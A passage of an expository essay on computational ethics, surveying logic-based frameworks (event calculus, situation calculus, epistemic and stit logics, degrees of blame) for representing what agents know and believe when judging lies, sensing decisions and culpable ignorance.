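# Representing what agents know and believe in computational ethics: lying, disclosure and information sharing

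## Why a program that judges actions needs to represent what agents know

Computational ethics, or machine ethics, means writing moral principles as formal models or programs that can judge or guide actions. A programmer describes a situation and a set of moral rules in a formal language, and the program works out which of the available actions the rules permit. People usually do this work for two reasons. The first is that artificial agents make more and more decisions without a person approving each one, for example in medicine and transport, and somebody has to build moral limits into them. The second is philosophical. A theory has to be made explicit before it can run as a program, and doing this exposes gaps and ambiguities that can go unnoticed in prose.

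The best-known examples in the field concern physical acts, such as diverting a runaway trolley. Speech is harder to judge because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the speaker believed. Similarly, a person who says nothing may be keeping a secret or may have nothing to tell. To distinguish these cases, a program needs to represent the agent's epistemic state, which is everything the agent knows, believes and is unsure of at a given moment.

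Logicians have developed detailed ways to represent what agents know and believe, but mostly for purposes other than judging actions. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), for example, studies lying in formal logic but sets aside its moral and intentional aspects. Programs that make moral judgments about actions tend not to represent what anyone believes.

### One framework and its four models

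*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) presents a system in which this gap is easy to see, because so much else in it is explicit. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, computer scientists in Paris, wanted to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They thought earlier systems had claimed to do this while still relying on the programmer's moral judgments. Their main example is a 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for the trolley problem, where an agent can save five workmen from a train either by switching it onto a side track, where it kills one person, or by pushing an onlooker in front of it. That program contains a rule against intentional killing. But *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia,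 2015) points out that the programmer has already marked the death in the pushing case as intentional and the death in the switching case as not, so the program returns a moral answer that the programmer supplied.

The 2017 framework divides the work among four models. The action model lists fluents, which are properties that can change over time, and events, each with preconditions and effects. Some events are actions, which an agent must perform, and the others happen automatically as soon as their preconditions hold. Given a starting situation and a chosen action, the action model produces a trace of what is true and what happens at each time point. The underlying formalism is the Event Calculus, a logic from 1986 for reasoning about how events change the world. The causal model links the events and fluents in the action model's trace into chains, where an event leads to a fluent it brings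 about and a fluent leads to an event that has it as a precondition.

Neither of these models contains any ethics. The model of the Good evaluates events based on rights or on values such as helpfulness. Its weights reflect the number of people, the group they belong to and the importance of the value. The model of the Right then applies a moral theory and labels each action permissible or impermissible.

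The authors' test case is a doctor with three experimental treatments. Of 100 patients who take treatment Alpha, 15 recover, 20 die and 65 stay as they were. One of the theories of the Right is a simple code of conduct that forbids killing, and its central rule takes one line:

```
imp(conduct,A) :- act(A), cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". Action A is impermissible under the code if A is an action and some killing is among its consequences (S is the simulation, T the time, N the number of people and G their group). A companion rule makes every other action permissible. When the doctor gives Alpha at time 0, it causes a bad reaction in 20 patients at time 1. That reaction is the precondition of the automatic event `kill`, so `kill` occurs. The causal model links these steps, so `kill` is a consequence of giving Alpha, and the rule against killing makes that action impermissible.

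All three treatments kill somebody, so the code of conduct rejects all three. Other theories give different verdicts on the same facts. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the best balance of the three, with 50 cured and 30 dead. The doctrine of double effect forbids reaching a good result by means of a bad one, and it rejects Gamma because 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who died. It permits only Beta, which cures 30 and kills 25. The program works out from the causal chain that Gamma uses people as a means, which is a real advance on labelling the death by hand.

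### Where "this is a lie" would have to come from

To explain what a duty is, Berreby and colleagues use the rule that lying is unethical, so that any utterance containing a lie is prohibited. Two years earlier they had also put lying beside stealing as an act wrong in its own nature, unlike pushing, which is wrong only in some circumstances. Neither paper codes the rule. A first attempt looks easy:

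```
imp(honesty,A) :- act(A), lie(A).
```

The program can derive `kill` from facts about treatments and patients, but it cannot derive `lie(A)` because the action model contains none of the facts it would need.

Suppose two receptionists each tell a patient that the clinic is open on a day when it is shut. One has seen the notice on the door but wants an easy afternoon. The other has an old timetable and believes it. Both perform the same action, with the same preconditions and the same effects, since the patient travels across town and finds a locked door. The event trace and the causal trace are therefore the same in both cases, and every theory of the Right gives both receptionists the same verdict. The programmer could distinguish them only by labelling one of the actions `lie` by hand, the same practice criticised in the case of the trolley program.

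One part of the framework already does something like this. It encodes Kant's formula that one must never treat people merely as a means by making an action impermissible if it causes an event that affects people and is not the action's aim. The aims are written into the program as facts. In the medical case, the programmer declares that the aim of giving each treatment is to cure, and the program takes the doctor's state of mind from that declaration. The paper acknowledges that it handles intention only implicitly and leaves it for later work.

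The framework could represent a belief as a fluent, since a fluent can stand for any changing property, but that fluent would have none of the properties of belief. The programmer would enter what each speaker believes, and the program would derive a lie whenever a speaker said something whose negation they believed. This would work for the receptionists, and the framework would not count it as cheating, because a belief is a fact about the situation and not a moral label. However, the program could still list a receptionist as believing both that the clinic is open and that it is shut, or as knowing something false. Reading the notice would also not change a receptionist's beliefs unless someone added a rule for it. Logics of knowledge and belief provide the rules that a bare `believes` fluent lacks.

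### Two cooks and an oven

A year later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) came closer to the problem in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*. They extended their framework with plans, omissions and a finer account of causes, because blame depends on more than whether an action led to an outcome. One question they ask is whether an action made its outcome unavoidable, which they illustrate with two cooks. The first lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen to turn it off, and a fire starts. The second also lights the oven and leaves, but thinks the baker on the next shift will use it and then switch it off. The baker doesn't turn up, and another fire starts.

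Most people would blame the first cook much more, and the paper does too, on the grounds that the *known* unavoidability of the fire suggests ill intent and liability. The code, however, computes whether the fire was unavoidable but not whether the cook knew that. It uses a property called "elicited necessity". Lighting the oven makes the fire necessary if the fire starts in every scenario that matches the actual one up to that moment and in which the cook lights the oven. To check this, the program builds a tree of simulations with a branch for each choice that anyone could have made, and it rejects the claim of necessity if any branch has a lit oven and no fire.

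The result depends on whether the baker could have come, regardless of what the cook thought. Suppose a cook wants a fire and is sure the building is empty, but in fact a baker has a key and could have come in. The program finds a branch in which the baker turns the oven off, so it puts this cook in the same class as the innocent one. Now suppose a cook sincerely expects the baker to come, not knowing that the baker has lost the key. No branch avoids the fire, so the program puts this cook in the class that was supposed to indicate ill intent. The causal property still matters for responsibility, and a paper about causality can fairly stop there; Berreby and colleagues explicitly leave intention and uncertainty to future research. But their two cooks differ in a way that the program cannot record.

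Another of their examples has the same gap and involves speech. John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. In the vocabulary of the 2018 paper, John *enables* Pat's action, and Pat *causes* the harm. An event enables someone's choice by making one of its preconditions true. Here, the precondition is most naturally that Pat knows where Sam is. So even the causal analysis needs a fact about what someone knows, yet it leaves out whether John knew what Pat intended or believed what he was saying.

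Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) describe ACE (Action-Causality-Ethics) as a continuation of this series. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), again including Ganascia, describe the earlier frameworks as models of physical action and add a way to judge utterances by checking them against the speaker's beliefs.

### The murderer at the door

The case of John, Pat and Sam resembles the oldest test case for any theory of lying, in which a murderer comes to a house and asks where his intended victim is hiding, and the host must decide whether to lie. As Icard and colleagues recount the dispute, the French writer Benjamin Constant argued in 1796 that an unconditional duty of truthfulness would be absurd, because truth is owed only to those who have a right to it, and the murderer has forfeited that right. Immanuel Kant replied in 1797 that truthfulness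 admits no exception, even towards a murderer. He added that a liar is answerable for the harm that follows, because speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true. For example, if the victim has slipped out unseen, a host who believes he is still inside and says "he isn't here" has lied, even though the statement is true. Any formal treatment of the case therefore has to represent what the host believes separately from where the victim is, and it also needs some account of what the murderer knows.

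### Knowledge and belief in two worlds

In the logics that follow, whatever an agent knows is true in the actual world, but what it believes may be false. For an agent a, K_a p means that a knows p, and B_a p means that a believes p. Let p be "the friend is in the house", h the host and m the murderer.

A possible-worlds model, also known as a Kripke model, represents what agents know through the situations they cannot rule out. Two worlds are enough here. In world w1 the friend is in the house and p is true. In world w2 he is elsewhere and p is false. Each agent has links from each world to the worlds that, for all the agent can tell there, might be the real one:

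| Agent | Links from w1 | Links from w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | w1 | w2 |
| Murderer | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |

An agent knows a statement at a world if the statement is true at every world the agent's links lead to from there. Suppose w1 is the actual world. The host's only link leads to w1, where p is true, so the host knows p (K_h p). The murderer has links to both worlds, and p is true at one and false at the other, so he knows neither p nor its negation.

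The model handles higher-order belief, a belief about someone's beliefs, by applying the same definition to statements about knowledge. At w1 the host knows that p, and at w2 the host knows that not-p. The murderer can't tell which world is actual, but in both the host knows *whether* the friend is in the house. The murderer therefore knows that the host knows this, which is why he asks. The host knows that the murderer doesn't know, so a lie might work. The model represents all of this with two worlds and six links. Showing what happens to the links after the host answers requires a way to change the model.

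The usual logic of knowledge goes by the name S5 and the usual logic of belief by the name KD45. They differ in one principle:

| Principle | In S5 (knowledge) | In KD45 (belief) | Condition on the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_a p → p | does not hold | every world has a link to itself |
| Consistency | follows from truth | B_a p → ¬B_a ¬p | every world has at least one link |
| Positive introspection | K_a p → K_a K_a p | B_a p → B_a B_a p | two links in a row imply a direct link |
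| Negative introspection | ¬K_a p → K_a ¬K_a p | ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p | worlds with links from the same world have links to each other |

Under KD45, agents do not believe contradictions, and they are aware of what they know or believe and of what they do not. S5 adds that whatever they know is true. To model a murderer who wrongly believes that the friend has gone, we give him only two links, one from w1 to w2 and one from w2 to itself. At w1, he then believes not-p even though p is true. These links satisfy KD45 but not S5, which requires a link from w1 to itself.

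In both logics, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, however long the proof, and has perfect insight into its own mind. Real people have neither ability. This idealisation probably matters little for a question as simple as where the friend is hiding, but it would matter more when someone's blame depends on what they ought to have worked out.

### Plain lists of facts, and what they leave out

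A simpler alternative is the belief base, a plain list of the facts an agent takes to be true, without possible worlds. Icard and colleagues use one list for the speaker and another for the actual state of the environment. An assertion is honest if its content appears in the speaker's list or follows from it by the causal rules, and true if the same holds for the environment's list. They judge one agent at a time and argue that this requires nothing more elaborate. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey of definitions, covers a related approach in which an agent speaks from an altered copy of its knowledge base. The agent lies by adding items, at least some of which it believes to be false, and withholds information by leaving items out. According to the survey, such approaches omit some necessary conditions or include them only implicitly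 through the surrounding framework.

The framework from Icard's group and the earlier frameworks all use answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming suited to default rules with exceptions. A default conclusion stands until something defeats it. For example, a bird flies unless it turns out to be a penguin, and an action is permissible unless some rule makes it impermissible. ASP expresses this with `not`, which means "cannot be derived". An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules fully support. To test a candidate set, one deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the set contradicts, then removes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. The candidate is an answer set if these rules produce exactly that set.

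For example, a program might contain the fact that `a` is an action and the rule that an action is permissible if it is not impermissible. The set in which `a` is permissible passes the test, but the set in which it is impermissible fails because no rule produces that conclusion. A program can have several answer sets, which helps in representing choices. In the 2015 trolley program, one rule makes the agent pick either the switch or the push, and another discards any set that contains an impermissible action. Berreby and colleagues report that only the answer set with the switch remains.

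These programs also use the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever is not listed as true counts as false. In the 2015 code, a single rule says that if nothing shows that a fluent holds, its negation holds. This is convenient and mostly harmless for trains and tracks, since a programmer can list every person on the line. It causes problems for beliefs, because a speaker whose belief base lacks p may believe that p is false or may have no opinion, and the assumption treats both cases the same way. Suppose a host says "he's in the garden" to get rid of a caller looking for his friend. The host gets the same label whether he is sure the friend is in the cellar or has no idea where the friend is. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their model therefore cannot express bullshit, an assertion made by a speaker who believes neither the statement nor its negation.

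In the possible-worlds picture, a list that settles every fact as true or false describes exactly one world, so an agent with such a list has a link to only one world. Such a list can't represent the murderer in the table, who has links to both worlds. ASP doesn't require this restriction, because it has a second negation, written ¬, for stating that something is false. A belief base could therefore contain p, ¬p, or neither. Icard's group chose the two-valued reading, which keeps the moral evaluation simple because each combination of a belief base and a decision has exactly one set of consequences.

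A model that allowed for missing opinions would still leave out the murderer's knowledge that the host knows. Beliefs about beliefs need nesting, which Icard and colleagues leave to modal logics, a family that includes S5 and KD45. Those logics take more computing resources. Ten independent yes-or-no facts fit in a list of ten lines, but in a modal model an agent who is unsure about all ten has links to 1,024 possible worlds.

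## Acting on incomplete knowledge: sensing, expected outcomes and blame

Many moral decisions depend on facts the agent doesn't have, even when no communication is involved. A driver cannot see round a corner, and a doctor may have to prescribe before the test results arrive. These cases are simpler than lying because they involve one agent's knowledge of the world and no beliefs about beliefs, yet researchers in the field have given them little attention. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), classifies systems by where their moral guidance comes from, how they reach decisions and how researchers evaluate them, but has no category for what the agent knows.

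*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) adds moral tests to an existing logic that represents actions and what an agent knows. Its examples are driverless cars and social robots.

### Situations, and what sensing does to them

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced and Raymond Reiter later refined, is a logic of change like the Event Calculus. In it, as Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, explain, a situation is a state of the world together with the history of actions that led there from a starting situation s0. The term do(a, s) names the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Every fluent F has a successor state axiom, which fixes its value after any action:

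```
F(do(a, s))  ≡  γ⁺(a, s)  ∨  ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) )
```

Here γ⁺ gives the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ those under which it makes F false. So F holds after the action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action did not make it false. Because of the second case, the programmer doesn't have to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, such as the color of a car when it brakes.

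Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque added knowledge to this logic in 1993, and in a longer paper in 2003, by treating it as one more fluent. K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s cannot rule out that it is in s′. Knowing p means the same as in a possible-worlds model, with situations in place of worlds. Since K is a fluent, it needs a successor state axiom too. For an action sense_f, which reveals whether f is true, the axiom is:

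```
K(s″, do(sense_f, s))  ≡  ∃s′ ( K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(sense_f, s′) ∧ ( f(s′) ≡ f(s) ) )
```

After the agent senses f, its alternatives are the old ones moved forward by one action, except those that disagree with the real situation about f. An ordinary action involves no such comparison, so every alternative in which the action is possible moves forward, and the agent learns little more than that the action took place.

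Son and Baral (2001) trace the idea to an earlier formula by Robert Moore. They report that Scherl and Levesque proved, for their own version, that sensing changes no fluent except K and that other actions change K only as appropriate. Looking down a road therefore changes what a car knows about the pedestrians there, but not where they are.

The axiom works well as long as the real situation is among the agent's alternatives, which the logic S5 guarantees for knowledge. It fails for an agent that is certain of something false. Suppose the side road is empty in every alternative a car considers, and the car then senses people there. The axiom removes all the alternatives because they disagree with the real situation. With no alternative left in which a statement could be false, the car "knows" every statement, including contradictions. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019),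 which uses the situation calculus to model causes from an agent's point of view, discusses replacing knowledge with beliefs and rules for revising them.

### The car and the side road

Pagnucco and colleagues build two consequentialist tests and one duty-based test on this logic. The consequentialist tests judge an action by the consequences that the agent knows of or expects, which also matters for judging utterances. The first evaluates only the final outcome, and a plan passes if it reaches the goal, the agent can carry it out, and it is morally no less desirable than the alternatives. The second evaluates every sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The duty-based test requires the agent to act on the duties it knows it has, and it gives dutiful actions priority within the consequentialist tests. To run any of these tests in ASP, a programmer supplies the agent's initial knowledge,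 the axioms for each action, the goal and a function that scores how good an outcome is.

In the running example, a driverless car detects a pedestrian ahead and cannot stop in time. If it goes straight, it kills the pedestrian. It can also swerve left into a side road, where two people are crossing, but it doesn't know they are there. Its third action, sense-left, lets it check whether anyone is on the side road.

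To put numbers on this, suppose the car thinks that the side road either is empty or has two people in it, with equal chances. The table counts deaths:

| Plan | If the side road is empty | If two people are there | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swerve left | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sense left, then choose | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without the sensor, the verdict depends on how the program combines the two columns. Averaging them permits both going straight and swerving, while minimising the worst case permits only going straight. Pagnucco's group later examined four such rules from game theory and found that the choice of rule changes which actions are permissible.

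Adding the sensor removes most of the disagreement. Sensing first is never worse than either of the other plans in any possible situation, and it has the lowest average. The worst-case rule still allows the car to go straight without looking, but only because that plan ties with sensing first.

In the real situation, the car senses the road to its left and finds two people there. This rules out the alternative in which the road is empty. Swerving would now certainly kill both people, so the tests permit only going straight. If the road had been empty, the tests would have permitted only swerving.

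One person dies in the real situation whether or not the car looks before going straight. In their 2024 paper, Limarga and colleagues turn five consequentialist principles into filters on plans and define a property called consequential equivalence, under which two plans that end in the same state must receive the same verdict. If a state includes only physical facts, "go straight" and "sense left, then go straight" end in the same state, so no principle with this property can prefer the second. The advantage of looking shows up only when a test compares plans across all the car's alternatives.

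Knowing all the facts does not settle the moral question either. In an example where going straight kills one person and swerving kills two others, Limarga and colleagues' utilitarian filter keeps only going straight, if goodness is the number of people left alive. Their "no new harm" principle rejects any plan that causes a harm another available plan would avoid. It permits neither plan if the programmer lists each death as a separate harm, and both if the only harm listed is "somebody dies".

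The duty-based test raises a different problem. Suppose a car has a duty to give way to ambulances. A car that hasn't heard the siren doesn't know that the duty applies, so the test lets it drive on. This seems right if the ambulance is out of earshot, but not if the car has switched off its microphone.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Learning something can change what an agent ought to do even when no physical fact changes. Philosophers often illustrate this with the Miners' Puzzle, which *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) uses to motivate a logic of obligation under uncertainty. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking one would send all the water into the other and kill anyone inside. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts fill halfway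 and only the lowest miner dies.

Cignarale's expected value is an average over the worlds that an agent cannot rule out, with equal weight for each. Counting deaths in the same way gives:

| Option | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If they then hear tapping and learn that the miners are in A, the second column no longer applies, and the expected deaths become 0 for blocking A, 10 for blocking B and 1 for blocking neither. They now ought to block A, although the miners were in A all along.

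This is puzzling because a simple argument seems to prove the opposite. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Yet blocking either shaft without knowing where the miners are would be reckless. One solution is to read each conditional as a claim about what the rescuers ought to do given the information in its "if" clause. The rescuers have neither piece of information, so it doesn't follow that they ought to block a shaft.

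Partial evidence may not be enough to change the obligation. If the rescuers think the miners are in A with probability p, the expected number of deaths from blocking A is 10 × (1 − p). This is lower than the one death from leaving both shafts open only when p is above 0.9. At 80 per cent confidence, they still ought to leave both open, even though this is certain to kill someone and blocking A would probably save everyone.

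### When an agent ought to look first

The same calculation can show that an agent ought to find out more before acting. The value of looking is the expected number of deaths under the best choice without looking, minus the expected number if the agent looks and then chooses. This is 1 − 0 = 1 for the miners and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the car. The agent ought to look if the delay from looking would cause fewer expected deaths than this.

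Looking has no value when no possible result would change the choice. Suppose the rescuers have a listening device that is right 80 per cent of the time. Whatever it reports, they will be at most 80 per cent sure where the miners are, so they will leave both shafts open anyway. A device that is right 95 per cent of the time would lower the expected deaths from 1 to 0.5, so they ought to use it.

The value of sensing also depends on how unsure the agent already is. If q is the car's probability that two people are in the side road, the expected number of deaths is 1 for going straight, 2q for swerving and q for sensing first. The value of sensing is the smaller of 1 and 2q, minus q. It is greatest at q = 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so a car that is wrongly certain the side road is empty would calculate no benefit from checking.

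A program that scores one action at a time can miss the value of sensing, because sensing changes only K and its benefit comes from the choice that follows. The program has to compare whole plans with branches, such as "sense left; if the road is empty, swerve; otherwise go straight". Cignarale describes the most desirable action as one that both significantly reduces uncertainty and leads to better consequences. Sensing fits that description only if the evaluation includes the later choice.

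The agent must also be able to follow the plan. According to Scherl and colleagues, in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, a good plan never leaves the agent without the information it needs to choose its next action. "Block the shaft with the miners in it" would save all ten in either case, but the rescuers cannot carry it out because they don't know which shaft that is. They can follow "Listen, then block the shaft with the miners in it" if the listening device is reliable.

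There are sometimes good reasons to keep information from an agent. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that receives requests from three patients. A request might be for a glass of water or for resuscitation, but the designers deliberately hide its urgency from the robot because patients would otherwise be tempted to mark every request as urgent. The robot works instead from the probabilities of what each request involves. A rule requiring it always to find out would undo this arrangement, and the calculation for a single decision does not include the resulting harm to the whole ward.

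Baum and colleagues also doubt that expected outcomes should always determine the choice. In one case, the robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation now, but it has too little charge to resuscitate the patient and then reach the charging station. If it is confident enough that several other patients will need resuscitation later, leaving to recharge would save more lives in expectation. They think that at least some ethicists would say it should stay, and that people who saw it leave would stop trusting it. They therefore want explicit moral principles to restrict the robot's options before it picks the one with the best expected outcome.

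### Blame and what the agent thought possible

People assign blame after an action, often when everyone knows how things turned out. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. Their degree of responsibility measures how close an outcome came to depending on one agent's act, given all the facts. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has responsibility 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. An act that is no part of the cause has responsibility 0.

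The degree of blame is the responsibility the agent could expect to have, averaged over the situations it considered possible before acting:

```
blame  =  sum over situations s of   Pr(s) × responsibility(s)
```

In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

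This definition deals with the cooks whom Berreby and colleagues' causal test could not sort correctly. If a cook lights an oven and no baker comes, the fire depends on the cook's act and responsibility is 1. If a baker comes and turns it off, there is no fire and nothing to be responsible for. The cook's blame is therefore the probability that the cook gave to no baker coming:

| What the cook thought | What was true | Blame for the fire |
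|---|---|---|
| Certain that nobody could get in | Nobody could | 1 |
| 95 per cent sure that the baker would come | The baker stayed away | 0.05 |
| Certain that nobody could get in | A baker had a key | 1 |
| Certain that the baker would come | The baker had lost the key | 0 |

The degree of blame matches how most people would judge the third and fourth cooks, which the causal test did not. It still doesn't depend on what a cook wanted, so a cook who hoped for a fire and one who merely accepted it as a side effect can both score 1.

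Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", makes a yes-or-no distinction instead. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) illustrates it with a bomb squad inspired by a *Mission: Impossible* film. Two linked bombs, L and B, each have a red wire, a green wire and a separate detonator with a fail-safe. Cutting the red wire is right if the bomb's fail-safe is active, and cutting the green wire is right if it isn't. If neither fail-safe is active, both bombs explode anyway. Ethan goes to secure the detonators, but the radios fail. Luther, at bomb L, and Benji, at bomb B, have to cut at the same moment without knowing whether Ethan succeeded.

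Ethan has secured only the detonator for B, so Luther should cut green. But Luther doesn't know what Ethan did, and red is the better bet because it is the right wire for Luther's bomb in two of the three cases where the squad can still succeed. Luther and Benji both cut red, and bomb L explodes. In a second version, Luther is secretly working for the terrorists. He finds out what Ethan did and cuts red so that L will explode.

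The formula [luther]ˣ d_L means that Luther sees to it that L detonates at the next moment, and it is true in both versions. With K_luther in front, it means that he *knows* he is doing so, which is true in the second version but false in the first, whichever option he chooses. The first Luther does know that he is cutting the red wire, and the logic can represent this knowledge along with his ignorance of what the cut will cause. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take it as largely undisputed among logicians in this area that responsibility depends partly on such knowledge. The formula supports the conclusion that ignorance excuses the first Luther, but that conclusion is a moral judgement that the formula does not express.

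They also distinguish knowledge by when the agent has it. Ex ante knowledge is what agents have before choosing, ex interim knowledge is what they have after choosing but before learning what others chose, and ex post knowledge is what they have once everyone has acted. Hindsight is ex post, so judging the first Luther by it would hold him to information he couldn't have used. Even ex post, he may not learn everything, because the blast is so powerful that nobody can tell whether one bomb exploded or both.

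The two approaches differ on the first Luther. If he ignores the hopeless case and treats the other three as equally likely, cutting red has a one-in-three chance of setting off L, so his degree of blame for that explosion is 1/3. But cutting green would have had a two-in-three chance, and it seems harsh to blame him at all for taking his safest option. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner addressed this in 2018 by comparing an act's chance of causing the outcome with the chances under the alternatives. By that measure, Luther gets no blame for cutting red rather than green.

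### When the ignorance is the agent's own fault

All these accounts assign an agent less blame for harm if it acts without sensing first. Suppose the car swerves left without sensing and kills the two people there. It gave that outcome a probability of one half, so its degree of blame for their deaths is 1/2. Its blame would have been 1 if it had sensed them and swerved anyway, and 0 if it had never considered that anyone might be there. Ignorance is a poor excuse for people who avoided finding out what they were doing, a problem philosophers call culpable ignorance.

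Chockler and Halpern reply by changing the epistemic state that goes into the formula. If a doctor prescribes a drug with no idea that it is dangerous, and it kills the patient, the doctor's blame relative to what they actually believed is 0. But if medical journals had reported the danger, a court could use the same formula to calculate blame relative to what the doctor *should* have known, and the result might be close to 1. The formula can't determine what the doctor should have known, so somebody has to decide that. If a programmer writes in the answer, the program again returns a moral judgement that the programmer supplied.

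A second reply is that the fault occurred earlier. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he failed to read the journal that warned against it. She separates the harmful treatment from the earlier failure to read, which she calls the "benighting act", and asks how far blame for the earlier act extends to the later one. Epistemic situation calculus suits this approach because it treats sensing as an action that can be part of a plan. When the car swerves without looking, a program can find that, given the information the car had just before the swerve, a better plan was available. The fault is then the decision to skip the sensor, and nobody has to stipulate what the car should have known.

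The second reply works only if the agent had some doubt at the earlier time. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that blame for ignorance must ultimately trace back to something the agent did while aware that it was wrong, which would excuse many people. Calculating the expected value of checking can excuse agents in a similar way. A car that is certain the side road is empty assigns no value to checking, so none of its decisions was a mistake given what it believed, unless it became certain through earlier carelessness. Such an agent can be blamed only under the first reply, which requires a standard, independent of the agent's own beliefs, for how confident it was entitled to be.

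Baum and colleagues instead suggest moral principles about what an agent ought to do given the actual state of the world, regardless of the agent's information. On this view, swerving into two people can be wrong even if all the car's evidence indicated that the road was empty. Ignorance affects how much the car is to blame, but it can't make a harmful act right. The view doesn't specify which ignorance is excusable. It also implies that the mine rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, but they can't follow this advice because they don't know where the miners are.

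None of these models can represent culpable ignorance that comes from failing to draw an inference. Agents in the situation calculus can fail to gather information, but like agents in S5, they know every logical consequence of what they know. A doctor who has read both the warning and the patient's chart but never connected them therefore counts as having known about the danger.

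## Defining lies, bullshit, half-truths and withholding in a logic of belief

In the examples of the car and the mine rescuers, the uncertainty was only about physical facts. Judging what somebody says also means considering the hearer, because on most accounts a liar wants the hearer to believe the lie. Logicians need a definition of lying before they can write it as a formula, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

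### The conditions philosophers dispute

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A lie requires a statement, so someone who fakes a limp or wears a wedding ring while unmarried may deceive people but does not lie. Silence is not a lie either, unless the people involved treat it as an answer. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a California perjury case, a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand counted as answering "no".

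The condition that the speaker believes the statement to be false excludes honest mistakes and true statements that mislead. In one standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. Some philosophers would call her answer a lie. Others want to widen the condition so that speakers lie whenever they assert something they don't believe, even if they don't think it false. Bullshit would then be a kind of lie.

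The third condition matters when someone other than the addressee is listening. If two gangsters know that the FBI is tapping their phone, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up, he is trying to deceive the FBI but is not lying to it. Read strictly, the condition also makes it impossible to lie to a robot, because it requires the addressee to be a person.

Most of the recent argument is about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who tells a dean that he didn't cheat in an exam. The student knows that the dean is sure of his guilt, and he doesn't hope to change the dean's mind. He denies it because the dean only punishes students who confess. Carson calls this a lie, though it doesn't meet the traditional definition. But without the intention to deceive, a definition needs another way to separate lies from jokes and lines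 in a play. Carson proposes that liars guarantee the truth of what they say. Critics reply that the student can't be guaranteeing anything to a dean who already knows he cheated.

Dictionaries often add that a lie must be false. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* is the usual counterexample. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. He believes Gris is somewhere else, but Gris has moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers catch him there. Under the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, as did the host whose friend had slipped out unseen.

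A few philosophers build morality into the definition of lying. For Hugo Grotius, a lie violates the hearer's right to judge freely. A would-be murderer has forfeited that right, so a host who misdirects him at the door is not lying. This definition would be awkward for computational ethics, because a program would have to settle the moral question before it could classify the utterance.

### Adding intention and communication to belief

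Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, turn these conditions into a logic they call BIC. It has three operators, where a is the speaker, b is the hearer and σ is any statement:

- B_a σ means that a believes σ.
- I_a σ means that a intends σ to be the case.
- C_ab σ means that a communicates σ to b, in words or otherwise.

Belief follows the rules of KD45. Intention and communication follow a weaker system, KD, in which agents never intend or communicate a contradiction. They do intend every logical consequence of what they intend, and the same holds for communication. Under further axioms, agents are aware of what they intend and communicate, and they never communicate anything unintentionally. An agent may be a person, a robot or a program, so this logic covers lies told to robots.

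Sincere communication has the simplest definition, C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ, which means that speaker a tells hearer b that σ and believes it. In *intentional* sincere communication, the speaker also intends the hearer to believe σ, which adds I_a B_b σ.

The host and the murderer can illustrate the dishonest acts. In most of what follows, the host believes that his friend is upstairs.

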